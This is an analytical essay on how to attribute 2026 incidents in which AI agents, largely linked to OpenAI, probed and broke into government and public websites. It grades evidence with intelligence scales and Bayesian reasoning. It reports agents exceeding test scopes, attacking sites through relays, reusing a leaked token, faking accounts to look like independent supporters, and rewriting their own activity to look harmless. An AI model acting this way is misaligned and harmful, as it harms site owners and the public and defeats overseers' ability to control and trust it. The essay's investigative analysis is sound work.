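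The match doesn't identify the operator, because anyone, including Google's rivals, can download DeepSearchQA from Hugging Face. Some news coverage nevertheless treated Google as a suspect because it published the test. The summary of Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) says the evidence points to "rogue Google and OpenAI agents", and Veja's *Agentes de IA tentam invadir sites dos governos dos EUA e Canadá* also names both companies. The link to Google that Cable and colleagues describe is the benchmark. The researchers also warned that attribution was uncertain for the requests to Library and Archives Canada, but Veja applies that warning to the Education Department requests. On 26 September, OpenAI was still investigating the Education Department case, according to Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização*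 (2026).

A private question would be much stronger evidence of who the operator is. If two sites contain the same detailed question and nobody has published it, it probably came from whoever wrote it or someone they shared it with. The DseWiki tasks have not been found in public tests, which therefore supports the case against OpenAI. The question itself has to match, though, not just its topic, because many students and health workers might look up cancer in Iowa.

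### When a relay hides the sender

The agents sent their requests through Arquivo.pt, so the Education Department's log of 17 June should show the archive's addresses. An employee who looked those up could reasonably conclude that a Portuguese archive had sent 200,000 requests in a day. The archive's public records would correct that mistake, but they don't show who asked it to make the requests.

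A relay service can also make unrelated visitors look related. If a student and an agent both use Arquivo.pt to save pages from the same website on the same afternoon, the website's log will show the archive's address for both, and an analyst who groups requests by address will put them in one cluster. Once the analyst knows that both requests came through the relay, the shared address has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would appear whether or not the requests had the same source.

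The choice of relay may be slightly more informative, because few people use a web archive to query a government database. Such a habit can still spread, or arise separately in several companies' agents. The requests to Library and Archives Canada also came through Arquivo.pt, sought similarly obscure records and included attempts to find security weaknesses. Cable and colleagues call these tactics consistent with activity they had attributed to OpenAI, but they don't confidently attribute the Canadian requests to the company. Their caution seems right, because many agents could behave in these three ways.

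An analyst can just as easily mistake one agent for several. An agent that tries three relays in a row appears in the target's log as three visitors from three organisations. To reconstruct the sequence, the analyst has to ignore the addresses and compare what each visitor was trying to get.

A relay's operator can be a victim too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits to a citation tool's settings and believes they were meant to make the tool fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to use its public note-taking service the same way. If such an attempt had worked, the other site's log would have contained Wikimedia's addresses, and the site's owner might have blamed Wikipedia.

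Although the Foundation was investigating its own platforms, it still writes "we believe" when it attributes most of the activity to OpenAI, and it complains that attribution was difficult and took effort. A relay's private logs may show the address that submitted each request, which would take investigators one step closer to the sender. If that address belonged to Azure, they would again have to work out which of Azure's customers had used it.

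### Imitation and false flags

A false flag is evidence that someone plants to make another party look responsible. No research on these cases has shown that anyone planted traces to incriminate OpenAI, but some people would have a motive. OpenAI says a network of probably inauthentic social media accounts made entirely false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. False posts are much easier to produce than false server records, but if OpenAI's account is right, the posts suggest that some groups would welcome evidence against the company. A rival, a critic or someone who wanted attention could also have a reason to plant some.

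Most of the indicators would be easy to forge. Typing "OpenAI" into a username takes seconds, adding "oai" to thousands of requests takes one line of code, and renting an Azure machine for a few hours is cheap. A forger might also be able to prompt visits from OpenAI's headquarters by reporting the wiki to the company.

Faking all the DseWiki activity would be much harder. The forger would have needed to produce about 17,000 edits over six weeks, most of them on research questions, and arrange for ChatGPT's tool to read the pages soon afterwards. The easiest way would be to run thousands of agents on OpenAI's models, in which case the claim about the developer would still be true and only the claim about the operator would be false. A small find, such as a few edits with suggestive names, could be entirely fake.

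Labels from before an investigation becomes public deserve more weight because fewer people knew what to imitate. As an example with invented figures, suppose half of the agents in question would choose a name in the style of "OAIResearchMar26". Before publication, *s* and *f* might add up to 1%, which gives a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50. After publication, hoaxers and curious readers might raise the sum to 25%, and the ratio would fall to 2.

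The relevant date differs for each indicator. The DseWiki names became widely known on 4 September, the "oai" package names on 11 September and the tags in the Education Department requests at the end of September. An edit from June that contains one of the names is therefore fairly safe from imitation, if the server's date is reliable. The latest urlquery scans that Cable and colleagues report are from 16 September, by which time anyone could have copied the names. Even in June, a few people could have seen them, including the wiki's moderator and other readers of the site.

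An agent can imitate another agent's style without intending to deceive anyone. An anonymous website has republished the DseWiki swarm's pages in searchable form, and its introduction, *Explore like your agent did*, invites agents to read them and see "which conventions worked". An agent that followed this advice could adopt the swarm's names and page layouts while working for a different company. Another page on the site, *The 2026 wiki swarm*, claims that agents from other cloud providers began using the same message boards after the disclosure. If this unverified claim is true, a new post in the old style on one of those boards is very weak evidence of who developed the agent behind it.

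If investigators keep an indicator private, a later trace containing it is hard to explain as imitation, but outsiders can't check any link that depends on it. When collusion.wiki released the agents' posts, it helped volunteers find more sites but also gave imitators thousands of examples to copy.

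## How are the signals combined and graded by confidence?

An investigator who has matching dates, addresses and labels still has to decide how much they prove together, and then choose words that accurately convey that level of confidence. Intelligence agencies and security companies have worked on both problems for decades. The researchers who reported on agents in 2026 used much of the same vocabulary, but often without the definitions that go with it.

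### Scales that already exist

The most explicit scale is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive on analysis in US intelligence agencies, better known as ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) Analysts who express a probability in words have to choose from one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
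| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive keeps these terms apart from *confidence*, which describes the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the source material and the analyst's understanding of the subject. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of being heads. Someone who has never seen the coin and suspects that it may be weighted might give the same estimate, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change it a lot.

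To avoid confusion, the directive does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It gives percentages only for likelihood and does not define levels such as "high confidence", so two analysts can use that phrase for evidence of quite different quality.

The Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence and is still used by NATO forces, grades a source separately from its information. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F means the source's reliability cannot be judged, and 6 means the same for the information's accuracy. An improbable report from a usually reliable source, for example, is graded B5.

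This separation suits agents' traces. A wiki's server reliably records that someone typed "OpenAIResearcher" on a given day, but OpenAI may not have made the model. Grade 1 is the most open to misuse, because it requires confirmation from independent sources. The OECD's three entries on the German wiki would not qualify, because they share the same reporting.

Security companies also tend to name a cluster before they name an actor. Mandiant, for example, gives a new cluster a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". It used UNC2452 for the intruders behind the SolarWinds software breach, which became public in December 2020. It didn't merge that cluster into APT29, a group it links to Russian intelligence, until April 2022. In the meantime, analysts could add or remove traces without taking a position on whether Russia was responsible.

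In a similar case at RubyGems, Socket named the campaign GemStuffer. The name did not imply a culprit, so it was still usable after researchers pointed to OpenAI. A name like "the OpenAI swarm" includes the attribution, so anyone who files a new trace under it attributes that trace to OpenAI, perhaps without meaning to.

### How researchers graded their findings on agents

The security company Enkrypt AI has published a grading rule for its catalogue of incidents, the *Agent Incident Registry*. Each record needs a source that the company has retrieved and a sentence quoted verbatim from it. Records with only secondary evidence get medium confidence, and the company quarantines leads it can't verify. Two people applying this rule would usually reach the same grade. But the grade reflects the sourcing, much as the letters of the Admiralty code do, so a record that accurately quotes a researcher's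 own report can meet this standard even if the researcher is wrong.

Cable and colleagues divide their urlquery evidence into "higher" and "moderate" confidence, but neither their chart nor their summary defines the grades. "Higher" is a relative grade, so evidence that receives it might still fall short of what an intelligence analyst would call high confidence.

It is also unclear which claim the grades cover. Agents may not have made the November 2025 scans, and if they did, they may not have been the same agents as in the later activity. Cable and colleagues say they are less confident that the agents were the same, but their chart calls the scans "potential" agent activity, which concerns whether agents were involved at all. With a single grade, readers can't distinguish between a scan that almost certainly came from an unrelated agent and one that may not have come from an agent.

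*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes its whole account of the German wiki with a single phrase, "best guess". Anyone can check some of the claims, such as that the agents shared answers, by reading the posts, but the claim that OpenAI employees found out depends on an inference about visitors' addresses.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, was "highly confident" that an agent-controlled browser had crawled its pages in bulk. It examined the full traffic and found that the visitor loaded every part of each page, closely resembled ordinary Chrome on Windows, and seemed to adjust its requests to what it had just seen. These are good reasons to think the visitor was an agent, but they don't show who made or ran it.

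Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher, used a term of likelihood instead, judging it "highly likely" in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (2026) that OpenAI agents were responsible for the activity. That phrase is in neither set of ICD 203 terms, but the nearest ones, "very likely" and "highly probable", mean 80–95%. Howard-Jones gives the main evidence just before the phrase but doesn't give a percentage there, so readers have to estimate one themselves. The title omits the qualification.

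### Why the Canadian requests remain unattributed

Cable and colleagues were more cautious about the 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada's collection search, saying they "do not confidently attribute" the hacking attempts among them to OpenAI. They point out that the requests resemble activity they had attributed to the company in the period, the use of Arquivo.pt, the search for obscure records and the small number of attacks.

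None of these similarities is very specific. Agents' traffic through urlquery was heavy from mid-April to 22 June, and two days picked at random from May and June would both fall within that period about 75% of the time. The match in dates is therefore at most about 1.3 times as likely if the same agents were responsible as if an unrelated visitor was. Looking up obscure records is just as typical of genealogists and of any developer's research benchmark.

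Other cases had more specific links. The attempts to hack Data USA and the Australian health-statistics site hit services that the German wiki agents were already known to have used. At the US Department of Education, thousands of requests carried an "oai" tag, and many matched a published test question. Cable and colleagues describe no such tag, matching test question or earlier target for the Canadian requests.

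The refusal to attribute is sensible, but its wording is ambiguous. Cable and colleagues may think there is at most an even chance that OpenAI's agents were responsible, or they may think it likely but consider the evidence too weak to rely on. ODNI's standards would require an analyst to state the likelihood and the confidence in separate sentences. Readers could then tell whether new evidence would need to raise the researchers' estimate or only their confidence in it.

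The official responses do not establish who was responsible. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the researchers notified the Canadian government on 28 September and that the government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. That finding concerns damage and does not identify the source of the activity. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and was in contact with Canadian officials. A company in OpenAI's position would probably do both whether or not its agents were responsible.

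The case for attributing the activity to OpenAI also became slightly weaker in October, when Transluce published the volunteer's post about MiniMax, GLM and Grok models at the US Environmental Protection Agency. If several companies' agents behave aggressively when they can't reach public data, that behaviour is weaker evidence that any one company's agent was responsible.

### The UNCTAD scans, claim by claim

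The urlquery data that Cable and colleagues released included many requests to UNCTADstat, the public statistics site of UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. Howard-Jones examined these requests more closely. There were more than 16,500 scans between 13 April and 19 June 2026, on subjects such as food trade, plastics and countries' productive capacities.

A program almost certainly submitted most of the scans, which averaged more than 240 a day for 68 days. The evidence for an agent is also good. Howard-Jones describes a gradual improvement over several weeks, from attempts that returned nothing usable to scans that fetched data in bulk. A programmer working on a scraper could make the same progress, but some of the mistakes, which apparently came from bad guesses about the cause of each error, fit an agent better. The sender disguised parts of its requests to get past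 a filter that did not exist. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* reports that it also reacted to failures as if its access key were wrong, and tried other names for the key.

The link to the German wiki agents depends mainly on activity from the evening of 6 June. Scans of the plastics data ran at 21:06 and 22:40 UTC. At 23:20, a user called "PublicDataResearchAgentT93214" created a page on FractalWiki, another wiki those agents used, and listed the exact web addresses from the scans. Howard-Jones then looked at the 54 Azure IP addresses behind that page and other UNCTAD-related edits and searches on the wikis, and found that 45 had also edited DseWiki.

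That overlap is very hard to explain by chance. If each Azure address used by an unrelated customer had a 1% chance of having also edited DseWiki (an invented and probably generous figure), we would expect about 0.5 matches among 54 addresses. One Azure customer was therefore very probably responsible for most of the edits in both sets. The address that created the 6 June page matters most, because the link between the scans and DseWiki would be weaker if that address were among the nine that did not match.

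The IP addresses belong to visitors to the wikis, however, and not to whoever submitted the scans. What connects the scans to the wiki page is the list of web addresses, and urlquery's public results were open to anyone. Another agent could have found the scans there and posted the list 40 minutes later. The argument is therefore a chain. If there is a 95% chance that whoever made the scans also made the page, a 95% chance that the page belongs to the DseWiki activity and a 99% chance that OpenAI was behind DseWiki (again invented figures), the whole chain holds with a probability of

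0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89

or 89%, which is lower than for any single link. OpenAI could still be responsible if the chain broke, because there is other evidence.

That other evidence includes the labels "CHATGPTTEST1" and "OAI_META_1312", which are among the names the sender gave to pages built for the scans. The first dates from 13 May, 11 days before the first successful post on DseWiki, so nobody could have copied it from there. But a customer trying out ChatGPT might well type "CHATGPTTEST1", so it is better evidence of the developer than of the operator. The case for OpenAI as operator relies more on the shared addresses, because the company has acknowledged the activity on DseWiki as its own.

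The evidence is weaker for April. The events of 6 June directly concern two sets of scans, and the earliest labels in Howard-Jones's timeline appeared a month after the first scan. Extending the attribution to all 16,500 requires assuming that the same sender was responsible throughout. The steady development of one method supports that assumption but does not prove it. The end date doesn't support it, because the UNCTAD scans stopped on 19 June, three days before the DseWiki edits and most of the other urlquery traffic.

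The model, the team and the instructions remain unknown. A label like "OAI_META_1312" does not identify a model version, and a shared pool of Azure machines could serve several teams or run separate jobs for one customer. Howard-Jones could not establish whether the UNCTAD agents were the same ones as on the wikis, or even whether they had the same set of questions.

The requests also fit too many possible questions. On 21 April, a scan returned productive-capacity scores for Norway, Iceland and Denmark. The agent may have had to find the highest score, the largest gap or the fastest growth, all of which would require much the same data. Howard-Jones suspects that the questions came from a private set that OpenAI uses for training or evaluation, but calls this a reasonable guess. By contrast, in a case that Transluce published on 4 October, a volunteer traced the activity to a question about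 a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner in Humanity's Last Exam, a public test for AI models, but could not identify the model or the operator.

OpenAI has not confirmed the UNCTAD attribution. It told The Wall Street Journal that it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing. TechRadar took this to imply "some form of ownership", but that inference is weak because OpenAI also contacted Canadian officials about a case that the researchers did not confidently attribute to it.

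A later statement is somewhat better evidence. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*, which cites TechCrunch, an initial review found that some of the activity overlapped with cases of model misbehaviour OpenAI had already investigated. The statement does not make clear how much of the UNCTAD activity overlapped, and OpenAI expects its investigation to take months.

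### Putting the signals together

With several signals, an investigator multiplies the starting odds (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio (LR) of each one in turn, which is the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR<sub>1</sub> × LR<sub>2</sub> × LR<sub>3</sub>

Suppose the owner of a small wiki finds an odd page and wonders whether the OpenAI agents from DseWiki wrote it. The owner starts with odds of 1 to 50. The page came from the same cloud provider (a ratio of 4.5), has a label in the agents' style (25) and deals with the same obscure question (60). All these figures are invented. The posterior odds are

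(1 ÷ 50) × 4.5 × 25 × 60 = 135

or 135 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%.

This is correct only if each ratio takes into account the signals already counted. For the question, *Q*, and the label, *L*, the right ratio is

P(*Q*, if the claim is true and *L* is present) ÷ P(*Q*, if the claim is false and *L* is present)

The figure of 60 might come from an estimate that 60% of the agents' pages contain the question, compared with 1% of other pages. But suppose that the label and the question both appear on one public page that anyone could have copied. The relevant comparison is then with other people's pages that already have the label. Many of these will be copies, and if 20% of them contain the question too, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3. The posterior odds fall to

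(1 ÷ 50) × 4.5 × 25 × 3 = 6.75

which is a probability of about 87%. The owner has the same three signals as before, but the chance of being wrong has risen from less than 1% to about 13%. In ICD 203's terms, the claim has dropped from "almost certain" to "very likely".

The starting odds can matter just as much:

| Prior odds | If the signals are independent | If label and question could come from one page |
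|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 1 to 50 | 99% | 87% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 87% | 25% |

Starting odds of 1 to 5 might suit a wiki whose host also runs DseWiki, while 1 to 1,000 would be more realistic for a page found by searching the whole web. Two careful people can therefore agree about every signal and still reach different conclusions, so they should state their starting odds.

Dependence between signals is probably the most common source of overconfidence in attribution, because each signal can be sound by itself and the error appears only when someone multiplies them as if they were independent. A practical test is to assume the claim is false and ask whether the first signal would make the second less surprising. For example, if a hoaxer who copied the label would probably have copied the question too, the two should count as little more than one signal.

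In the UNCTAD case, an investigator who had counted the 45 shared addresses should not add another factor for Azure, because they are all Azure addresses. The labels are more independent of the addresses, because someone could copy a label from a public page but not the address that the server recorded.

News coverage can also make one signal look like several. TechRadar and Fakti.bg both reported on the UN scans, but the evidence in their articles comes from Howard-Jones's analysis of a data set that Cable and colleagues assembled. An error in that data set would affect the analysis and both articles.

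A calculation like this can also look more exact than it is, because investigators rarely measure the inputs. If each of the three ratios in the example were a third of its stated value, the 99% would become 83%, and the 87% would become 20%. A range calculated from low and high values of the ratios is therefore more honest than a single figure.

Researchers could measure some of the inputs. For example, they could run other developers' models on similar tasks and count how often the models choose a label that refers to OpenAI. If none of 300 runs produced one, the true rate would be below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. If half of OpenAI's own agents used such labels, the ratio of their rate to that of the other models would be at least 50. This would not account for people who plant the label deliberately, because nobody can estimate their numbers from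 test runs.

### A scheme for grading each claim

The scheme below is a synthesis of the practices above, and no organisation has adopted it as a standard:

1. Give the cluster a neutral name and list the traces in it.
2. Grade every claim separately, including the claim that the traces belong together.
3. State the likelihood in ICD 203's terms. If the evidence hardly favours any answer, write "undetermined" instead of "unlikely".
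4. In a separate sentence, grade confidence as high (direct records leave no serious alternative), moderate (the records are good, but nobody has tested at least one plausible alternative) or low (the case rests mostly on resemblance).
5. Put signals that could have a common cause in one group, and count the group once.
6. Say what would move the grade up or down, date it, and keep the earlier version when it changes.

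The table applies the scheme to the UNCTAD scans. The grades are judgements based on the public evidence, not calculated scores.

| Claim | Likelihood | Confidence | What would move it up | What would move it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program submitted most of the scans | Almost certain | High | Submission logs from urlquery | Logs showing many people submitting by hand |
| An agent chose its own steps | Very likely | Moderate | Different responses to the same error | A script containing the whole sequence |
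| The 6 June scans belong with the DseWiki activity | Very likely | Moderate | A submitter's address that also edited DseWiki | Signs that the wiki page's author copied the list from urlquery |
| The April scans belong there too | Likely | Low | Matching labels or addresses from April | A different submitter in April |
| OpenAI made the model | Very likely | Moderate | A statement from OpenAI about these scans | Another developer's records matching the scans |
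| OpenAI was running the agents | Likely | Moderate | OpenAI's job records | A customer's account behind the scans |
| A particular model, team or set of instructions was responsible | Undetermined | Low | Transcripts; a private question that fits the requests | Does not apply until someone names a candidate |

The same scheme would rate it likely, with low confidence, that an agent sent the requests to Library and Archives Canada, and would leave the developer and operator undetermined. A label or string that also appears on DseWiki would raise the grade for OpenAI, as would a submitter's address in Arquivo.pt's private logs that matched one from DseWiki. Finding a task about Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911 in another developer's transcripts would remove most of the case for OpenAI.

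## What do the public traces leave undetermined?

In the UNCTAD case, claims about who was running the agents and what instructions they had have the weakest support. Further searches of the public web might not help, because the records that would settle these questions were never public. Companies still hold some of those records, and someone could check them. Others have expired, which may leave permanent gaps.

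### Whose agent it was

Several of the incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 happened while outside testers were running the models. On 25 July, for example, AISI started a hacking exercise in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access to download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved models from another lab.

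Some of this activity reached public services, so an outsider might have come across it. Anyone who recognised GPT-5.6 Sol in the traces would probably have held OpenAI responsible, although AISI had written the prompt and opened the internet connection.

One of the two OpenAI events could also have led an investigator to the wrong developer. Another lab's agent had publicly exposed a token (a kind of password for programs) for the code-sharing site GitHub, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused it. An investigator who grouped activity by token would put both agents in one cluster. If both were part of AISI's exercise, as seems likely, the cluster would correctly point to a single operator, but it would be a mistake to attribute all the activity to one developer.

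The tests run by Irregular pose a similar problem. If several developers' models reach the web through one tester's connection, the sites they attack may all log the same address, and the owners could easily conclude that one developer's model attacked them all. Irregular meant to keep OpenAI's models off the internet, but an error left them connected, and one broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the summer's disclosures, says Anthropic attributed its own three intrusions to a configuration error and a misunderstanding with Irregular. The Indian Express says Meta and Google have since reported similar incidents.

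Knowing the model and the operator wouldn't settle who was responsible. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone, but its prompt did not cover how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. OpenAI says it will review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Both organisations' choices may have contributed to the result, but the traces on GitHub would not reveal them.

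In principle, who was running an agent is one of the easier questions to answer. A company that runs its model on its own computers can normally see which account sent each request, so it can tell its own jobs from those of a customer or a tester. A developer has no such record for a model that anyone can download and run. The developer may also learn of an incident late. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, but OpenAI says it heard from AISI on 3 August. If a website owner had contacted OpenAI between those dates, the company might have sincerely replied that it knew of no such incident.

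### What the surviving records can't rule out

Asymmetric Security's 48-hour search of public records left some questions unanswered. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to read non-public files at Climate Reanalyzer, a climate-data website, and to break into the US Department of Education's database, but reports no sign that either succeeded. Agents did get into some staging environments (versions of a website that staff use for testing), including one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Some requests there returned data, all of it public as far as Asymmetric Security knows.

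Even so, Majid and colleagues say that public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data, because the agents' activity left gaps in several places:

- Private scans: from 14 June, agents created private accounts on urlquery, as The Indian Express reports. Their later scans may therefore be missing from the public results.
- Expired messages: some data passed through a notification service that deletes messages after 12 hours by default. The surviving traces show that data was moving, but not what it was.
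- Temporary mailboxes: agents opened disposable email accounts, one of which would delete itself after 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*.

Asymmetric could not have solved these problems even with more time, but other parties might be able to. Urlquery may still hold the private scans. The notification service has probably lost the messages. However, the target's server log may show how much data the server sent in reply to each request, and OpenAI's transcripts may show what the agents received. If those records are also gone, nobody will be able to establish what the messages contained.

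Reports of such investigations often say there is "no evidence of success", which means that investigators found no trace of an attempt that worked. For evidence that no attempt worked, they would need records likely to reveal a success, such as a complete server log in which every attempt failed.

The difference can be large. Suppose an investigator starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that agents obtained sensitive data from a website, and that the site's complete log would reveal this 95% of the time (all figures here are invented). If the log shows nothing, the chance falls to

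(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Now suppose that the investigator has only public traces, which would reveal a success 10% of the time because most of the relevant scans were private. Finding nothing then lowers the chance to

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.18

or about 18%, which is hardly lower than the starting figure.

Events in Australia showed that the public traces could miss a successful intrusion. When Cable and colleagues reported the attempts on the country's health-statistics site, they had seen no sign of success but warned that private scans could conceal one. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that an agent gained unauthorised access to non-public government information in an intrusion the prime minister announced the same day. Smalley identifies the target as Medicare,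 the national health programme, and says OpenAI had known since mid-August. The attempts on the statistics site may still have failed, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the researchers' findings that agents had obtained nothing private from the Australian government.

The silence of possible victims is also weak evidence that no intrusion took place. According to Lowenstein Sandler, none of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed. Anthropic found the intrusions after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, so for about three months neither the victim nor the developer knew about it.

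News coverage can also report attempts as successes. Smalley, citing an early post by Asymmetric, reports that agents "accessed data from 55 targeted websites", including those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. In a fuller post three days later, the company says the agents probed those two sites, which could mean they tried and got nothing. Until someone sorts the 55 sites by outcome, it is safest to treat the number as a count of targets. Smalley also notes that no outside expert had confirmed the findings at that point.

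### How many agents there were

Public records don't usually contain a count of agents. They contain counts of other things, none of which converts simply into agents.

| Unit | What it counts | Why it doesn't give the number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | One saved change to a page | One agent may make a single edit or hundreds |
| Post | A message, or sometimes each saved version of it | A corrected message may count twice |
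| Request | One call to a server | Loading a page can take dozens, and a stuck agent may send thousands |
| Scan | One link that a scanning service opened | It misses everything an agent did elsewhere |
| Name | One label that an editor chose | An agent can change its name, and several can share one |

Averages from other cases vary too widely to show how many agents were behind the 30,000 urlquery scans. The German wiki had about 4.6 edits per name. In the Hugging Face attack, the State of California counted about 700 agents and 17,600 actions, or about 25 actions per agent. On Moltbook, four accounts averaged almost 33,000 comments each. Applied to the scans, these rates give about 6,500 agents, 1,200 agents and one agent, respectively.

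The number of accounts is a particularly poor guide to the number of actors when an agent has a reason to look like several people. Lowenstein Sandler reports that in AISI's tests, one agent created fake accounts to appear to have independent support. An outsider who counted accounts would have mistaken that agent for a small group.

The best-known count of incidents is hard to interpret for similar reasons. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the company admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that only 27 of those cases were public.

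If the company counted the Hugging Face attack as one of the 80, that one loss of control would include about 1,200 agents on a shared message board and the 700 or so that carried out the attack. Reading "80 times" as 80 agents would then greatly underestimate the number involved. It would also be wrong to assume 80 attacks on that scale, since OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack was the most severe case it has found.

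KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the figure of 80 is higher than the number of incidents outside researchers have found. The difference between the two totals doesn't show how many incidents the researchers missed, because they have mostly counted websites. One job can visit dozens of websites, and several jobs can visit the same one. There is also no comparable figure for other developers, so the 80 can't show whether OpenAI loses control of its agents more often than they do. The company complains that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

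OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* explains that the company sends warnings when its models may have bypassed security, impaired a service or otherwise harmed a site. OpenAI will generally withhold recipients' names where needed to protect the recipients. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the sites they have found are on OpenAI's list, or how many sites on the list they have missed.

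Even a count from inside a test depends on how someone divides the activity into events. OpenAI describes the first of its two events in AISI's exercise as a single action, but it included reusing the token, trying to get round request limits and registering accounts with outside companies. Another analyst might have counted three events. The other lab's models had 17 events to OpenAI's two, but comparing how likely the models were to misbehave would also require knowing how many runs each model had.

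OpenAI could probably count its own agents from its job records, but it would have to decide whether a restarted job or an agent's helper counts as a new agent. The work will be slow because the company is searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

### Why the agents did it

A web address can show which statistic an agent was trying to retrieve, but not what its instructions allowed or why it chose a particular step. In Irregular's test, for example, the instructions said the model had no internet access, and OpenAI concludes that the model mistook the real website for part of the simulation. The same requests would have looked to the website's owner like a deliberate attack on a known target.

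Claims about what agents learned in training are equally hard to test from outside. Cable and colleagues write that the urlquery evidence is "consistent with, but does not prove" such learning. This wording is appropriate because evidence that fits one explanation can fit others just as well.

Asymmetric found a much faster change between 16 and 21 June, when agents seeking Australian data switched rapidly between tools and tactics. According to The Indian Express, the company says human attackers take months or years to change their methods this much. This could be learning, but there are at least two other explanations. Hundreds of agents might have been trying different things at once, without any single agent improving. Agents might also have been copying each other. On 21 June, an agent calling itself "ResearchHelperY" asked others on the German wiki for exact Australian prescription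 figures and for help retrieving them. If someone answered, other agents could have changed their methods within minutes without further training.

Public traces can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show which agent, or which version of a model, made each request. OpenAI could answer the question about training by comparing transcripts from successive versions. It could also give an early and a late version the same tasks, without access to other agents' messages, and see whether the later one tried more ways around the restrictions.

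Intent to conceal is harder to judge. The Straits Times headline describes agents covering up their tracks, but the article reports that Asymmetric could not tell whether they did so deliberately. An agent might have chosen a service with short-lived messages simply because it was convenient. OpenAI acknowledged in August that, in internal tests, its models had sometimes tried and failed to erase or alter their activity logs. This makes deliberate concealment more plausible, but it doesn't show that an agent used an expiring mailbox for that purpose.

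AISI's exercise provides better evidence. After a human reviewer challenged code that an agent had proposed to a public project, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The timing of the edits suggests a reason for them. An outsider might have been able to work out that timing from the project's history, but only someone with records of the agent's reasoning could know that it had considered a new identity.

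Those records vary in quality. Anthropic had its models' full reasoning for its three cases. AISI had only summaries supplied by the models' developers, which it warns may be less faithful than the original reasoning. It still can't say when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Full reasoning would help, but a model may not write down everything that influenced a decision. So even the company that made an agent may have to rely partly on interpretation to judge its intent, though anyone who has kept the prompt can easily establish its instructions.

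### The cost of each mistake

Because of these gaps, an investigator can blame the wrong party, or a website's staff can dismiss real agent activity as ordinary spam.

Blaming the wrong party can damage an innocent company's reputation and leave the real fault uncorrected. Lowenstein Sandler argues that confusing the three disclosures it compared would lead to the wrong remedies, because their causes differed. OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to be isolated, Anthropic's ran in one that someone had wrongly connected to the internet, and AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. If critics had blamed OpenAI for the events in AISI's exercise, OpenAI might have strengthened its own unrelated test environment, and AISI might have gone on giving agents internet access without clear rules for using it.

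The opposite error, mistaking agents' activity for ordinary spam, is easy to make because the activity can be spam. In September, OpenAI used the term "agent spam" for posts that alter other people's websites and leave the owners to clean up, and gave public wikis as an example. The German wiki's moderator and the RubyGems staff were therefore right about the effect on their sites. But calling the activity spam makes it seem familiar, and people usually delete spam without asking who sent it.

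At RubyGems, four months passed between the flood of packages and the public attribution to OpenAI's agents. Server logs can expire in that time. The attack on Hugging Face also happened during those months. If people had recognised the packages as agents' work in May, they could have started questioning OpenAI about its agents two months before the attack. This might not have prevented the attack, since different agents were probably responsible for it.

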